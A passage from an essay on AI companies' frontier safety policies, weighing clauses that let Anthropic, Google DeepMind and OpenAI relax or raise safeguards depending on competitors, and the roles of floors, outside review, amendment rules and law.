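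Anthropic's second version has a worse trigger but requires more of the company if it uses the exception. The exception applies only to rivals whose actions "pose a serious risk for the world", and Anthropic would have to press the US government to reduce the overall risk "to acceptable levels". This requirement is a burden, and it also expresses disapproval, because it implies that the risk Anthropic would be accepting is too high. The size of the burden is hard to measure, though, because Anthropic didn't say how much it would spend, and a company that has relaxed its own safeguards may welcome regulation that also restrains its rivals.

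The third version makes the disapproval clearer by listing recommendations for the whole industry next to the lesser measures Anthropic promises to take alone. Anthropic also commits to admitting when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from competitors' models. If it goes ahead partly because industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

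Google DeepMind has the loosest wording. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* repeats the previous version's statement that adopting certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This gives the company a reason to relax its safeguards without specifying when that reason applies or what obligations would follow. The company does promise to tell governments about models that pose unmitigated material risks to public safety, as iTnews reported in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, but this duty isn't tied to what competitors do. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The same update raised the company's security standard against misuse,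 so loose wording about competitors does not necessarily come with weaker safeguards.

### A low start can outweigh the direction

A developer's starting level of safeguards can matter more than whether it adopts a relaxation clause or a matching-up clause, though the matching-up clause sounds better. Suppose strong safeguards score 8 and basic ones 5. Developer A has a relaxation clause, so it starts at 8 and may drop to 5 if it can show that a rival is careless. Developer B has a matching-up clause, so it starts at 5 and must rise to 8 if it can show that its rivals are careful. If the evidence shows carelessness in 15% of cases, care in 15%, and is inconclusive in the rest, A stays at 8 in 85% of cases and B stays at 5 in 85%. A averages 7.55 and B averages 5.45.

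The comparison assumes that A would provide safeguards worth 8. Anthropic lowered its default partly because it thought it could not meet the strictest requirements alone, and starting at 5 is better than promising 8 and delivering 3. But a developer with a matching-up clause should have to explain why it starts where it does, because the clause can make a developer with a low standard look as if it is only waiting for others.

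Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for others. They suggest setting minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or requiring board approval for any model above a certain capability level. Neither would cost much or depend on what a competitor does.

### Who decides what is comparable

OpenAI's clause depends on the phrase "comparable safeguards," and the company decides for itself whether a rival has been careless, even though it benefits from finding that one has. Trade agreements have the same problem. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies agreements between governments that know more about the pressure they face than their partners do. Such a government has a reason to exaggerate that pressure. An investigation makes exaggerating harder, and having to give something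 up in return makes it less worthwhile.

The third version of Anthropic's policy has a review procedure that could serve as a template. When Anthropic needs an outside review of a Risk Report, it must choose reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. However, the policy requires this review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for it. Williams and Freund write that the company is, for the most part, "grading its own homework".

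Reviewers of this kind could also judge whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. They would need access to the rival, which has little reason to grant it to a competitor's reviewers. A shared evaluator that already works with both companies would have less trouble getting access. But its finding would help only if the developer had promised to abide by it. Australia's government had made no such promise when an independent authority judged that other countries had done enough on climate.

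### When the floor becomes the standard

A floor limits how far mutual mistrust can lower safeguards. In the earlier example, two companies kept lowering their safeguards because each underrated the other's. If both had promised never to go below 6, they would have stopped there.

But the number 6 might never have come up if nobody had written it down. Staff who want to release a model sooner can point to the floor as what the company has decided is enough. Similarly, the European Union kept to its unconditional 20% emissions target for 2020 even after deeper cuts had become cheaper. Companies could reduce this risk by stating the floor together with the higher standard they think right, as Anthropic does, and by reporting the gap between them.

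It also matters what happens if a developer can't meet its floor, because a floor without a consequence is close to a goal. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause in that case.

Stating disapproval has a similar weakness, because it is easy to do. Saying that the lower standard is wrong should make it harder for other companies to quote the clause as permission, and it sustains the belief that developers ought to do better. But people in Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment mostly followed what others did when it conflicted with what others approved of. The statement is therefore likely to help most while the clause remains unused, and least once the developer has lowered its standard.

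### The escape through amendment

A developer that finds an escape clause too burdensome can rewrite its policy, whereas a government can't rewrite a trade agreement by itself. Rewriting the policy may be the easiest way out of a commitment. When Anthropic replaced its policy, for example, its duty to lobby disappeared along with the footnote. Anyone who wants an escape clause to be burdensome to use therefore has to make the policy hard to amend too, for instance by requiring several months' notice before a developer may weaken a commitment.

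Anthropic's rule on notice has become slightly looser. In the second version of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. Under the third, it may publish them on the same day, so a competitor that relied on Anthropic's restraint could get no advance notice that it was ending.

Law can set minimum safeguards that no company can amend. When it introduced its framework for legal duties in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A relaxation clause can release OpenAI only from its voluntary commitments, so the wording of the clause matters less as the law requires more. But the law would have to specify the safeguards. If it only requires a company to publish and follow its own framework, the company may still be free to write the exception into that framework.
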